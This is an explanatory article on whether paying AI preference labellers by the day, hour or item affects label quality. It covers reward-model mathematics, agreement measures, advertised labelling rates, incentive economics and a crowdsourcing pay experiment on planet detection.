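# Paying annotators by the day or per item: effects on the quality of preference labels

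## Preference labels and the ways labellers are paid

Companies that train AI models hire people to compare the models' outputs. These labellers (also called annotators or raters) read a request and two answers, then pick the better answer. Each pick is a preference label. Developers use preference labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers people like. They also use the labels to check automated systems that grade answers in place of people.

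Buyers pay labellers mainly by the item or by time. Per-item pay, which economists call a piece rate, is a fixed sum for each judgement. Time-based pay, such as a day rate, depends on how long the labeller works, however many judgements they make. The choice matters because a labeller can nearly always go faster by reading less, and the buyer often can't tell. The size of the effect is harder to determine, because no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned preference labellers to a day rate or to per-item pay. The evidence has to come from studies of hourly or per-minute pay and of similar tasks.

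### One comparison, from prompt to reward model

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbots should use what they remember about a person, is a small example of how preference labels are collected. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a site that supplies participants for online studies, for a task of about half an hour at $14 an hour. Each participant saw a question from their own ChatGPT history with two answers side by side. The same model had written both answers, one with access to facts about the participant and one without. The participant chose one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and could add a note. The researchers collected 972 judgements, plus 75 repeats, and threw out 151 for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour.

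Developers usually discard much of that detail before training. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes early work at Anthropic that used an eight-point scale with no middle option, so labellers could not record a tie. Even there, the developers reduced each rating to which of the two responses the labeller preferred.

The signal trains a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which outputs people prefer. It gives each answer a score R, and the standard formula turns two scores into a probability:

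P(A beats B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If A scores one point above B, A has a 73% chance of winning. A label for A then widens the gap a little, and a label for B narrows it. Less likely labels change the gap more, so here a label for B has a strength of 0.73 and a label for A only 0.27. If A is better, one careless click for B therefore changes the gap nearly three times as much as one careful click for A. Random carelessness moves the scores closer together and makes the reward model's predictions less confident. A consistent habit does more harm, because if labellers skim and favour the longer answer, the reward model learns to favour length, and the developers then tune the language model to earn high scores from it. Lambert lists wordiness and formatting among the biases that enter through preference data.

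Labels also become less useful over time. Different models write differently, so developers want comparisons of answers from the model they are training now or a closely related one. They therefore want labels quickly, which makes per-item pay look attractive.

Preference labels are also needed to test automated judges, which are language models that make the comparisons themselves, cheaply and at scale. The labels show whether a judge chooses as people would. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 Prolific participants each made ten two-way choices from a pool of 50 pairs of arguments. The judge matched the majority's pick 72.0% of the time, but people don't match each other perfectly either. When the researchers left out one participant at a time, the judge agreed with the remaining participants at least as well as the omitted person did in 84.1% of cases.

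Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that an LLM judge rate every item while people rate only a subsample, with more human ratings where the judge predicts people's ratings poorly. This design uses fewer human labels and assigns more of them to the hard cases, so each careless label distorts the results more.

### Why there is often no right answer

The preferred answer only has to be better than the one it is compared with, so both may be wrong or both may be fine. There is also no answer key for questions such as which of two condolence letters is better.

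Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that problems with preference labels often arise before labellers disagree with one another. Decades of survey research show that people will answer a question on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot based on whatever they notice. Labellers also interpret the same instruction differently. "Helpful" can mean informative to one and emotionally supportive to another. The researchers accept that many comparisons avoid these problems because one answer is plainly better, but the problems can be large on questions about values. When the researchers filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

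Changing how labellers are paid can fix only some of the problems with preference labels. A labeller who doesn't lose money by slowing down may read both answers to the end. But no pay scheme will make two people mean the same thing by "helpful", and a buyer with that problem should rewrite the instructions before changing how it pays.

### Accuracy, agreement and self-consistency

Label accuracy is the share of labels that match a trusted reference answer. Buyers can measure it with gold questions, which are items with known answers mixed into ordinary work. A labeller who gets 43 of 50 gold questions right has a label accuracy of 86%. The measure depends on the quality of the reference answers. Trusted answers are easiest to find for clear-cut items, so the measure can overstate labellers' accuracy on hard ones.

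Agreement rate is the share of items on which two people give the same label. If they match on 70 of 100 comparisons, the rate is 70%. This sounds better than it is. Suppose both people flip coins. They both choose A a quarter of the time and both choose B another quarter, so they agree on half the items without reading a word. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, sets out the common correction, Cohen's kappa:

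kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 70% observed and 50% by chance, kappa is 0.4. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Two labellers who never read the answers can agree more often than if they flipped coins. If each clicks the left-hand answer 80% of the time and both see the answers in the same order, they agree on 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Two careful labellers who each find the better answer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently also agree on 68%, so the raw agreement rate can't distinguish the two pairs. Kappa can, because the left-clickers' chance agreement is 68%, which makes their kappa zero. Shuffling the order separately for each labeller also exposes the left-clickers, because their agreement then falls to about half.

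Low agreement can come from a hard task rather than from slacking. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, an automated judge and a human expert reached a kappa of only 0.52 on one classification task. Two human experts reached only 0.54 on the same task, so most of the difficulty was in the task itself.

Self-consistency is how often a labeller gives the same answer when shown the same item again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and repeated some of their comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". Random clicking on the five-point scale would match the original side about 40% of the time, so even the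 slight preferences carried some information. The sample is tiny, but these participants were judging answers to their own questions and didn't have to guess anyone else's taste, and they still contradicted or dropped about a third of their choices within days. There is little reason to expect two strangers to agree much more often than that on similar material.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues for using self-consistency to monitor preference labellers. It can work better than comparison with an expert under a wide range of conditions, especially when the choices are close to fifty-fifty. On such items the expert's choice is nearly random, so matching it reveals little about the labeller. But a labeller who always picks the longer answer is perfectly self-consistent, so self-consistency is safest when used alongside another measure.

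### Units of pay, and who pays whom

Scale AI, one of the big data vendors, has used the two main units of pay, the hour and the task, at the same time. AFP (2025) reported that Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier listed expert work at $30 to $50 an hour, while another subsidiary, Remotasks, paid around one US cent for tasks that could take hours. Some work pays a single fee for the whole project. For example, Mindrift's advert *Record Videos at Home for AI* offers $70 for a set of short home videos, although this is data collection, not labelling.

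The effective hourly wage, total earnings divided by hours worked, allows these payment methods to be compared. At 20 cents a comparison, a labeller who does 60 an hour earns $12 an hour and one who does 90 earns $18. The effective wage can also differ from the advertised one. Researchers who pay a fixed $7 for a session that should take 30 minutes can advertise $14 an hour, but a labeller who finishes in 15 minutes earns $28 an hour and so has the same reason to rush as anyone on per-item pay.

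Unpaid hours lower a labeller's effective hourly pay. A labeller who is paid $20 an hour for six hours but has to be at the desk for eight earns $15 an hour. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, in which US data workers describe their conditions, covers waiting for work and unpaid training.

The company that wants the labels often never meets the labellers, because it contracts with a vendor that recruits and pays them. Lambert gives the example of a contract worth about $500,000, which is small for the trade, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches while both sides work out what the instructions mean. Mercor, at the large end, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times report. That averages about $133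 each, but the contractors work different hours, so the figure is not a day rate.

Labellers can know very little about who buys their work. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), follows a Mercor worker under the pseudonym Katya, whose managers called the buyer only "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor soon announced that it was over. Some developers hire directly instead, such as the Canadian AI company Cohere, which has advertised for contractors to do preference and comparison tasks at CAD $30 an hour, 16 hours a week.

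An AI company's contract with a vendor and the vendor's contract with its labellers can use different units of payment. Suppose a vendor charges $2 per comparison and pays its labellers $20 an hour. Leaving aside other costs, it breaks even when each labeller completes ten comparisons an hour and profits from each one beyond that, so its supervisors may push for speed even though the labellers' pay doesn't reward it. If instead the AI company pays by the hour and the vendor pays per item, labellers may rush even though the company thinks it has paid for them to take their time. Judging a pay scheme therefore requires knowing how both contracts set payment.

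### The work and the advertised rates in late 2026

Labellers now do more than choose between A and B. On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a rubric, which is a detailed list of criteria for what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. AI companies want rubrics because a program can't judge the quality of a financial analysis the way it can test whether code runs. Katya's second project was closer to ordinary labelling. According to 凤凰网, she graded chatbot conversations on tone and on how well the bot had followed instructions. A flat fee per item is hard to set for rubric writing because one item may take two hours and the next five.

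Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* describes project-based contract work paid by the hour, and most adverts follow that pattern. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), an index of the platforms' job boards, listed 4,968 open roles on 5 December 2026. The median advertised rate was $50 an hour, and the typical range was $35 to $150. A day earlier, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate, roughly four in five.

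Specialists can be offered far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports offers of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. The careers site Built In found the vendor Surge AI offering $500 to $1,000 an hour to venture capital partners and startup CEOs. These are advertised rates, and as Katya found, an advert doesn't guarantee hours of work.

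Pay rates vary widely between platforms. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the median is $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, according to AITraining.jobs. A buyer who compares labels from an hourly platform with labels from a per-item platform is probably comparing two different workforces, so they can't attribute any difference between the labels to the unit of pay.

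### Day rates in current use

Some labellers are paid a true day rate, and the clear examples are Chinese. A recruitment notice from 腾讯 (2026), the internet company Tencent, offers interns 350 yuan a day to work on AI data in Chengdu. The notice lists 150 places across many kinds of work, and several of the text-labelling posts explicitly include RLHF. Interns in those posts also check the quality of labels and report unclear rules, and some of the specialist posts involve guiding outside vendors. Interns who stay on after graduating move to a monthly salary of 10,000 to 15,000 yuan.

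Wang's *DeepSeek job ads call for interns to label medical data* reported that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, offered 500 yuan (US$70) a day in 2025 to people with medical training who could work four days a week in Beijing. The Tencent internship pays less, about $49 a day at the same exchange rate, or about $6 an hour over an eight-hour day.

Some workers who collect data for robots are also paid by the day. *具身智能数据采集员* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes a shift from 9 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. spent steering a two-armed robot through repeated movements for 200 to 250 yuan. None of the three examples is a remote freelancer who only compares answers. Outlier, Cohere, Mercor and Surge AI, which hire freelancers or contractors, all quote hourly rates.

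## What each way of paying rewards

A labeller who gets 50 cents a comparison and spends a minute on each earns $30 an hour. At a minute and a half, the same labeller earns $20, so the extra care costs them $10 an hour. A labeller on a day rate of $160 earns the same at either speed, and would earn the same for doing no work. Per-item pay therefore discourages care, while a day rate discourages neither care nor idleness. Checks, quotas and the hope of more work can change these incentives.

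### How long a per-item labeller should spend

A labeller paid per item has to decide when to stop reading and answer. Biscione and Harris (2015) studied much the same choice in *Investigating decision rules with a new experimental design*. They showed 20 psychology students a gauge that filled up over time. A student who pressed a key won a point with the probability shown on the gauge, and otherwise lost one. Waiting improved the odds but used up the three minutes of play. The researchers tested four rules for when to press the key, and the students appeared to follow the one that maximises net gain per unit of time.

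The numbers in the following illustration are invented. Suppose that after t seconds of reading, the chance that a labeller matches the reference answer is

accuracy = 0.8 − 0.3e^(−t/60)

A labeller who spends no time on an item is guessing and is right half the time. Accuracy rises to 62% at 30 seconds, 69% at one minute and 76% at two minutes. It levels off at 80% because even careful people don't always match the reference label.

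The price is $0.50 a comparison. Let k be the expected penalty for a wrong label, which is the chance that the buyer checks the item times what the labeller loses if caught. A labeller who cares only about money chooses t to maximise earnings per second:

[0.50 − k(1 − accuracy)] / t

With no penalty, the labeller earns 50 cents for every comparison, so the best t is as close to zero as the interface allows. A small penalty doesn't change this. A pure guess is wrong half the time and earns 0.50 − 0.5k on average. The labeller therefore earns most by guessing as fast as possible until k reaches $1.00, when that average falls to zero.

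Above $1.00, reading starts to pay. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time as the solution of

(1 + t/60)e^(−t/60) = (0.50 − 0.2k) / 0.3k

| Expected penalty k | Best time per comparison | Accuracy | Hourly earnings after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1.00 | As short as possible | 50% | Limited only by clicking speed |
| $1.05 | 28 seconds | 61% | $11.90 |
| $1.20 | 62 seconds | 69% | $7.70 |
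| $1.40 | 96 seconds | 74% | $5.10 |
| $2.00 | 194 seconds | 79% | $1.40 |

In this model, a 90-cent penalty has no effect, but a $1.20 penalty leads annotators to read for a full minute. A buyer who tries a modest penalty and sees no improvement could wrongly conclude that penalties don't work.

Penalties also have to go beyond refusing to pay for wrong labels, which costs the labeller at most 50 cents per error even if the buyer checks every item. With a k of $1.20, if the buyer checks one item in ten, each error caught must cost the labeller $12, or the pay for 24 comparisons. Few people would accept a fine like that, but losing access to future work can have the same effect. Suppose an account on the platform is worth $600 more to the labeller than their next-best job, and one failed check in 50 leads to removal. Each failed check then costs the labeller $12 on average.

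As the last column of the table shows, at k = $1.20 the labeller grosses about $29 an hour but loses about three quarters of it to expected penalties. Even unlimited care would still leave some penalties, since one label in five would count as wrong. Where there is no right answer, the labeller is penalised for honest disagreement and earns more by predicting what the checker will prefer than by reporting their own preference, which is what the buyer wanted.

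### Prices, queues and real people

Raising the price doesn't make the labeller more careful in this model, because the time per item that earns the labeller the most depends only on the ratio of the penalty, k, to the price. A guess breaks even when k is twice the price. If the buyer raises the price from 50 to 60 cents and leaves k at $1.20, the labeller goes back to guessing. This is less of a problem when the penalty is removal from the platform, because better pay also makes the account more valuable.

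The model assumes that another item is always waiting. A labeller with 100 reserved comparisons and no other paid work can't earn more by rushing, only finish sooner. When labellers draw from a shared pool, each one can earn more by taking items before the others do. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks, and one said that extremely high rates cause people to rush before others finish the batch. This is only one person's comment, but it is consistent with the incentive to rush in a shared pool.

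A forced pause between items helps a little. Biscione and Harris show that a fixed delay lengthens the best decision time, because rushing then saves a smaller share of the total time per item. With a 15-second wait before each comparison, the best reading time at k = $1.20 rises from 62 to 74 seconds, and reading starts to earn more than guessing at a penalty of about 87 cents. With no penalty, the labeller still guesses after the wait.

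Real people are probably more careful than this. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, asked students to judge which way a cloud of dots was drifting. In all three experiments, every group was more cautious than the strategy that would have yielded the most correct answers per unit of time. The groups generally moved closer to that strategy with practice, although tiredness or boredom could also explain the change. The students worked for course credit, so no money depended on their speed. Still, a buyer who tests a per-item scheme for an afternoon may see more care than the same labellers will show after a thousand comparisons.

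It is also unclear how closely workers track their hourly earnings. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, cite an earlier study by Horton and Chilton in which workers responded to the price of a task but not to how long it took. The model therefore predicts the direction of the pressure more reliably than the number of seconds.

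### Easy items first

A flat price per item also affects which items get labels, because labellers who can skip items have a reason to skip the ones that take longer. Suppose accuracy rises half as fast when the two answers are long legal memos. The labeller then needs 124 seconds instead of 62 to reach the same 69% accuracy, still for 50 cents, so an hour of legal memos pays half as much as an hour of ordinary comparisons.

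Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a risk of paying per item for jobs such as drawing a box around every face in a photograph, where one picture may contain a single face and the next 14. Workers may complete the easy pictures and skip the rest, which pay less per hour. If the skip button is removed, the crowded pictures still pay less per hour, and some workers will rush them.

Mercor gives the same warning in its advice to buyers, and adds that separate prices for easy and hard items are difficult to maintain. Changes to the instructions also affect pay. If a new rule adds 30 seconds to a one-minute comparison, the effective hourly wage falls from $30 to $20 until someone renegotiates the price, which Mercor says can take weeks. With hourly pay, the buyer bears that cost and the labeller's income stays the same. Mercor recommends starting with hourly pay for these reasons. It has a commercial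 interest in how buyers pay because it takes a fixed percentage of what labellers earn, but the wage calculation is correct regardless.

Some annotation firms set their per-item price so that a typical labeller earns a target hourly wage. If the target is $15 an hour and labellers need a minute per item, the firm pays 25 cents per item. When labellers get down to 45 seconds, the firm can cut the price to just under 19 cents. Labellers who expect this cut have a reason to hide how fast they can work.

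### What a day rate rewards, and what a quota adds

Under a day rate, labellers' pay doesn't depend on how many items they finish. They can spend three minutes on a difficult comparison without losing money, but they also earn nothing extra for starting the next one. Economists call the resulting change in effort moral hazard. Herbst (2025), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, treats a fixed wage as a kind of insurance. It guarantees workers a return on each hour even when their output is unpredictable, so they have less reason to keep output up. Herbst estimates that hourly pay cut data-entry workers' output by about 6%.

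Employers can't predict from a day rate alone how long a labeller will spend on each item. That depends on the labeller's conscience, boredom and supervisor, so employers often add a quota.

Suppose the buyer expects 480 comparisons in an eight-hour day. That allows 60 seconds each, or 52.5 seconds if the labeller takes an hour of breaks. On the accuracy curve above, a labeller who spends the full 60 seconds reaches 69%, almost the same as a per-item labeller with an expected penalty of $1.20. A quota of 300 allows 96 seconds each, which raises accuracy to 74%. Until labellers meet the quota, they have the same reason to hurry as someone on per-item pay, and the pressure can be greatest at the end of the day. With a quota of 480, a labeller who has finished 380 comparisons after seven hours has 36 seconds for each of the last 100, and accuracy on those falls to about 64%.

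A quota limits the average time labellers can spend on each item but doesn't make them take that long. A labeller could click through all 480 comparisons in two hours and spend the other six on the phone. If the buyer lets people go home once they reach the quota, finishing in four hours doubles their effective hourly wage, so the day rate becomes per-item pay with a cap. A labeller who must stay until five o'clock has much less to gain from hurrying.

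Hourly pay can also reward speed. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that vendors who pay their staff by the hour may still set productivity quotas, as call centres do, to keep their prices competitive. For *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), a staffing agency recruited eight annotators for 17 hours a week over ten weeks, at $15 an hour with a minimum annotation speed. After a few weeks, one group of four received a 20% raise, to $18 an hour, for consistently beating the minimum with good agreement scores. The agreement condition discourages random clicking, but not bad habits that annotators share.

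A timer on each task is stricter than a daily quota. A labeller with 480 comparisons to finish by evening can spend 20 seconds on an obvious one and use the time saved on a hard one, but a timer prevents this. A Google Search rater wrote in Fortune (2024) that the few minutes allowed for each result were not enough to do the job properly. Mercor suggests capping the paid time per task to stop hourly labellers from dawdling, but acknowledges that the cap discourages people from taking on complex tasks that would run over it.

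### Days instead of hours

Hourly pay rewards taking longer. A labeller on $20 an hour who stretches eight hours' work over ten earns $200 instead of $160, unless the buyer caps the hours. On a day rate the extra two hours earn nothing, so the labeller has less reason to stretch the work within a day, but can still gain by making a five-day project last six days.

Buyers who pay by the hour need to know which minutes count as work. Mercor's *Contracts* describes weekly pay based on hours tracked in a program called Insightful. A tracker that recorded only keyboard and mouse activity would count a labeller reading two long answers as idle, and labellers would learn to keep clicking. A day rate needs little more than a record of attendance and a look at the day's labels, which is less intrusive but makes a wasted hour harder to spot.

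A tired per-item labeller who earns $20 an hour loses $20 by going home an hour early. If the buyer pays only for complete days, a labeller on a day rate of $160 loses all of it by leaving early, so they will probably stay and label badly when tired. But they can slow down or take a break without losing money, which a per-item labeller can't do.

Hiring by the day also lets the buyer punish poor work easily, by hiring someone else the next day. A labeller who earns $160 a day and could earn $100 elsewhere loses $60 for each day the buyer doesn't hire them. A labeller who expects 20 more days of work therefore has $1,200 to lose, and a 5% chance of losing it all because of one lazy day costs $60 on average. For a labeller who expects only one more day, the same risk costs $3. Projects in this trade can stop without warning, as Katya's did two days after she started, and labellers who expect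 that have little reason to protect their reputation with the buyer.

All of this follows from the terms of the contracts, not from experiments on preference labellers.

### Rewarding only what the buyer can count

The effort model treats care as time spent. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom (1991) make a more general argument, which explains why an employer might choose a fixed wage even when output is easy to count. They consider jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing. Incentive pay makes people work harder, but it also directs their attention towards the tasks it rewards.

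In labelling, the buyer can count comparisons but can't see how carefully anyone read them. For a worker who doesn't mind uncertain income, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best piece rate reduces to

best piece rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured output, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured part. The C terms describe how tiring the worker finds each kind of effort. Their ratio is the amount of care the worker gives up for each extra unit of effort on volume. Suppose one more label is worth 60 cents to the buyer, but producing it takes 45 cents' worth of care away from the other labels. The best piece rate is then 15 cents. If the lost care is worth 60 cents or more, the buyer shouldn't pay for volume at all. When the formula gives a positive rate, the rate should be lower still if the worker dislikes uncertain income.

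Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result, using a builder who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail. The proof needs four assumptions:

- Time spent on one part of the job adds to the strain of the other, so the two compete for the worker's effort.
- The employer has no measure of quality.
- The job is worthless if the worker puts no effort into quality.
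- The worker is willing to do a certain amount of work without any incentive.

Under these assumptions, the best contract is a fixed wage. A labeller who fits them will willingly work for, say, six hours at a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the time is divided, so they will read both answers in full if the buyer asks. If the buyer also pays one cent per comparison, clicking earns money and reading doesn't, so the labeller puts all their effort into clicking and the buyer receives many random labels. Hong, Hossain and colleagues, in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, found a milder form of this effect in Chinese factories, where workers on a piece-rate bonus sacrificed quality for quantity.

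The assumptions are extreme, and preference labelling meets some of them better than others. Gold questions give the buyer a partial measure of quality, at least on clear-cut items, and pay can then depend on it. Many labellers also want to get the answer right and won't stop reading for one cent, so a small piece rate does less damage than the proof suggests. But the case for a fixed wage depends even more on willing workers, because a labeller who would do nothing without an incentive does nothing on a day rate.

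Fear of dismissal can improve or harm label quality, depending on what gets people dismissed. Per-item workers have a reason to slow down if the buyer drops labellers who fail quality checks. But if the buyer drops those who miss the quota, day-rate workers will put volume first, and the fixed wage no longer protects quality.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula also covers the case where volume and care support each other. For example, learning the guidelines thoroughly can make a labeller both faster and more accurate. In that case, the ratio in the formula turns negative and the best piece rate goes up. This is more plausible in a labeller's first week than in their tenth, when there is little left to learn and the easiest way to go faster is to read less.

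A day rate can improve labels only on tasks where extra effort improves them. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho et al., 2015) calls such tasks "effort-responsive". If two condolence letters are equally good, a day rate lets the annotator spend five more minutes reading them without losing pay, but the label won't be any better.

Employers who pay a fixed wage can also keep people on task by limiting what else they do during paid time. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that these limits should be strictest where performance is hardest to measure, and they predict that pay will depend more on performance for people who work from home. Annotation work only partly fits this prediction, because remote freelancers are mostly paid by the hour, but tracking software gives the platforms some of the control that an office would.

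Their model also implies that a buyer with mixed work should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. For example, the buyer could pay one labeller per item for comparisons with a checkable answer, such as two solutions to an arithmetic problem, and pay another by the day for comparisons of tone or tact. If one labeller does both and only the arithmetic earns extra, the tone comparisons will suffer.

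### Who accepts each offer

The method of payment also affects who takes the job. An hourly wage can attract slower workers, a problem known as adverse selection. For example, if three labellers can choose between 50 cents a comparison and $16 an hour, and Ana does 40 comparisons an hour, Ben 30 and Chloe 20, they would earn $20, $15 and $10 an hour on per-item pay. Ben and Chloe therefore choose the hourly wage, and Ana stays on per-item pay. The hourly workers average 25 comparisons an hour, against 30 for the whole group, so each of their labels costs the buyer 64 cents instead of 50, even though nobody has slowed down.

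To the buyer, the selection of less productive workers into hourly pay looks just like moral hazard. As Herbst explains, the gap in output between hourly and piece-rate workers is the sum of hourly pay's effect on the people who choose it and how much those people already differed from the rest. Herbst separated the two by randomising the hourly offer and then, after people had chosen, raising the wage of some who had accepted less. Workers who accepted different offers but end up on the same wage have the same incentives, so any remaining difference in their output comes from who accepted each offer.

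Closer supervision may help if people slack off on a fixed wage, but it won't make Chloe as fast as Ana. To attract Ana, the buyer has to offer more than $20 an hour, and Ben and Chloe will then expect the same.

For preference labels, though, Ana's departure may benefit the buyer. Herbst measured the value of data-entry output, where a fast and accurate typist is clearly worth more. Ana may do 40 comparisons an hour because she reads quickly, or because she reads only the first paragraph of each answer. If she is skimming, the hourly offer has filtered out a bad labeller, and the buyer pays 14 cents more per label for better work. If she reads quickly, the buyer has lost its best labeller. The buyer can't tell which from output counts, so it needs to measure accuracy before deciding whether the selection was adverse.

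## Experiments comparing pay by time with pay per item

No experiment has compared the two kinds of pay for preference labellers, so the closest evidence comes from other online tasks, where the results on quality differ. People searching for planets were more accurate when paid by the minute than when paid by the item, but typists made more mistakes when paid a fixed sum than when paid for each correct sentence. The results probably differ because the typists' per-item pay covered only correct work, which buyers of preference labels can rarely arrange.

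### Searching for planets

Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, ran the closest direct test. They borrowed a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers search data from the Kepler space telescope for planets around distant stars. Kepler measured each star's brightness about every half hour. During a transit, when a planet passes in front of its star, the brightness graph dips. A planet the size of Jupiter would dim a star like the Sun by about 1%, and one the size of Earth by only 0.01%. Stars also flicker and the measurements contain small errors, so it's easy to miss a real transit or mistake noise for one.

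The researchers recruited workers on MTurk and gave them a short tutorial. Each worker then saw one graph at a time, with about 1,600 measurements from 35 days, and drew a box around anything that looked like a transit. Workers could stop after any graph, and the task ended after one hour or 200 graphs. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to be paid per graph, per mark or per minute, regardless of accuracy. A banner on the screen showed the payment method and the total earned so far.

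The researchers could still measure accuracy, because the Planet Hunters team had added artificial transits to some real graphs. The experiment used 250 graphs with up to six of these planted transits and 750 with none, as far as anyone knew. The researchers rated the difficulty of each planted transit with a simple ratio:

difficulty = typical jump between neighbouring measurements / depth of the dip

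At 0.2, the dip is five times as deep as the noise and fairly easy to see. At 1, it can be hard to distinguish from the noise. The planted transits were spread roughly evenly between these values.

Accuracy consisted of precision, the share of a worker's marks that landed on a planted transit, and recall, the share of planted transits that the worker marked. A worker who marks every wobble gets high recall but low precision, while one who marks only the obvious dips gets high precision but low recall.

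Three safeguards blocked the crudest ways of getting paid without doing the work. Workers had to spend at least five seconds on each graph, they could draw at most eight marks on it, and the task ended if they did nothing for three minutes.

### Making the wages comparable

The researchers wanted all three groups to earn about $4.80 an hour, so that unequal hourly earnings could not explain any difference in their work. Experienced MTurk workers considered $6 fair, and the researchers chose a slightly lower rate so that some people would quit before the limit and explain why.

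The researchers based the first pay rates on the volunteers' records. If paid workers behaved like the volunteers, 5.57 cents a graph, 4.53 cents a mark and 8 cents a minute would all come to $4.80 an hour. But in a pilot with just over 200 workers, the per-graph group averaged $8.06 an hour and the per-mark group $10.99, and some workers made more than $30. Workers compared their earnings on forums, and many people came looking for well-paid work.

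A buyer who sets a per-item price based on how fast its own staff or hourly-paid labellers work can make the same mistake. In the pilot, paying per graph cost 68% more per hour than the researchers had planned.

For the second round, they cut pay to 3.31 cents a graph and 1.97 cents a mark but kept the per-minute rate the same. They also excluded everyone from the pilot and asked workers not to discuss the task. In this round, 356 workers labelled more than 17,000 graphs.

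| | Per mark | Per graph | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 118 | 121 | 117 |
| Effective hourly wage | $4.80 | $5.58 | $4.80 |
| Graphs per worker | 39 | 61 | 46 |
| Seconds per graph | 28.02 | 21.35 | 34.65 |
| Marks per graph | 1.90 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| Precision | 63.5% | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| Recall | 48.5% | 45.4% | 49.7% |
| Time inactive | 10.1% | 9.7% | 14.9% |

The per-graph workers still earned 16% more per hour than the others, because they worked faster than they had in the pilot. Low pay therefore can't explain why they were less accurate than the per-minute workers.

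### Slower and somewhat more accurate

Workers paid per minute spent 62% longer on each graph than workers paid per graph. About 71% of their marks were correct, compared with about 66% for workers paid per graph, and they found about 50% of the planted transits, compared with about 45%. At these wages, each graph cost 4.6 cents with per-minute pay and 3.3 cents with per-graph pay, so paying per minute cost the buyer 40% more.

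Some of the extra time was idle. The software counted workers as inactive when they did nothing on screen for 30 seconds or more. Inactive time made up 14.9% of the total on per-minute pay and 9.7% on per-graph pay. These figures include time people spent staring at a difficult graph, so they probably overstate idleness. Excluding all inactive time, the per-minute workers still spent about 29 seconds on each graph, compared with about 19 for the per-graph workers.

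On the same graphs, the volunteers had a precision of 65.6% and a recall of 51.8%, so they found slightly more of the transits than the per-minute workers but made more false marks. They took about 50 seconds per graph, although their version of the task could include extra questions. The per-minute workers, who had a short tutorial and earned $4.80 an hour, therefore did about as well as the volunteers, some of whom were keen amateur astronomers.

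Workers paid per mark drew 41% more marks than the per-minute workers but found no more transits. Most of the extra marks seem to have been on the empty graphs, since the precision and recall figures imply only about 10% more marks on the graphs with planted transits. The researchers measured accuracy only on the graphs with planted transits, so the precision of 63.5% probably understates how many false marks these workers made.

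They didn't have to be dishonest to do this. Mao and colleagues suggest that a worker who is paid for each transit may subconsciously see more of them in an ambiguous graph. Similarly, in preference labelling, a buyer who pays for each error flagged, or for each criterion in a rubric, gives the labeller a reason to find errors that aren't there or to split one criterion into three.

Extra time alone didn't make workers accurate. Workers paid per mark spent longer on each graph than those paid per graph, but a smaller share of their marks were correct.

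### How certain the planet results are

All three groups differed from one another in seconds per graph, with p-values below 0.0001. The per-minute workers had higher precision than the per-mark workers at all four levels of difficulty, with p-values below 0.005 at all but the hardest. On the hardest graphs, the per-graph workers had the lowest recall, significantly below both the per-mark workers and the volunteers.

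The paper doesn't report a separate significance test for the overall accuracy gap between per-minute and per-graph pay, the result that matters most when choosing between a day rate and per-item pay. Its tests compare error rates graph by graph, although each worker labelled dozens of graphs. Each group had about 120 people, and one careless worker on per-graph pay who reached the limit of 200 graphs would have done nearly 3% of that group's work. A few such workers could noticeably change the average.

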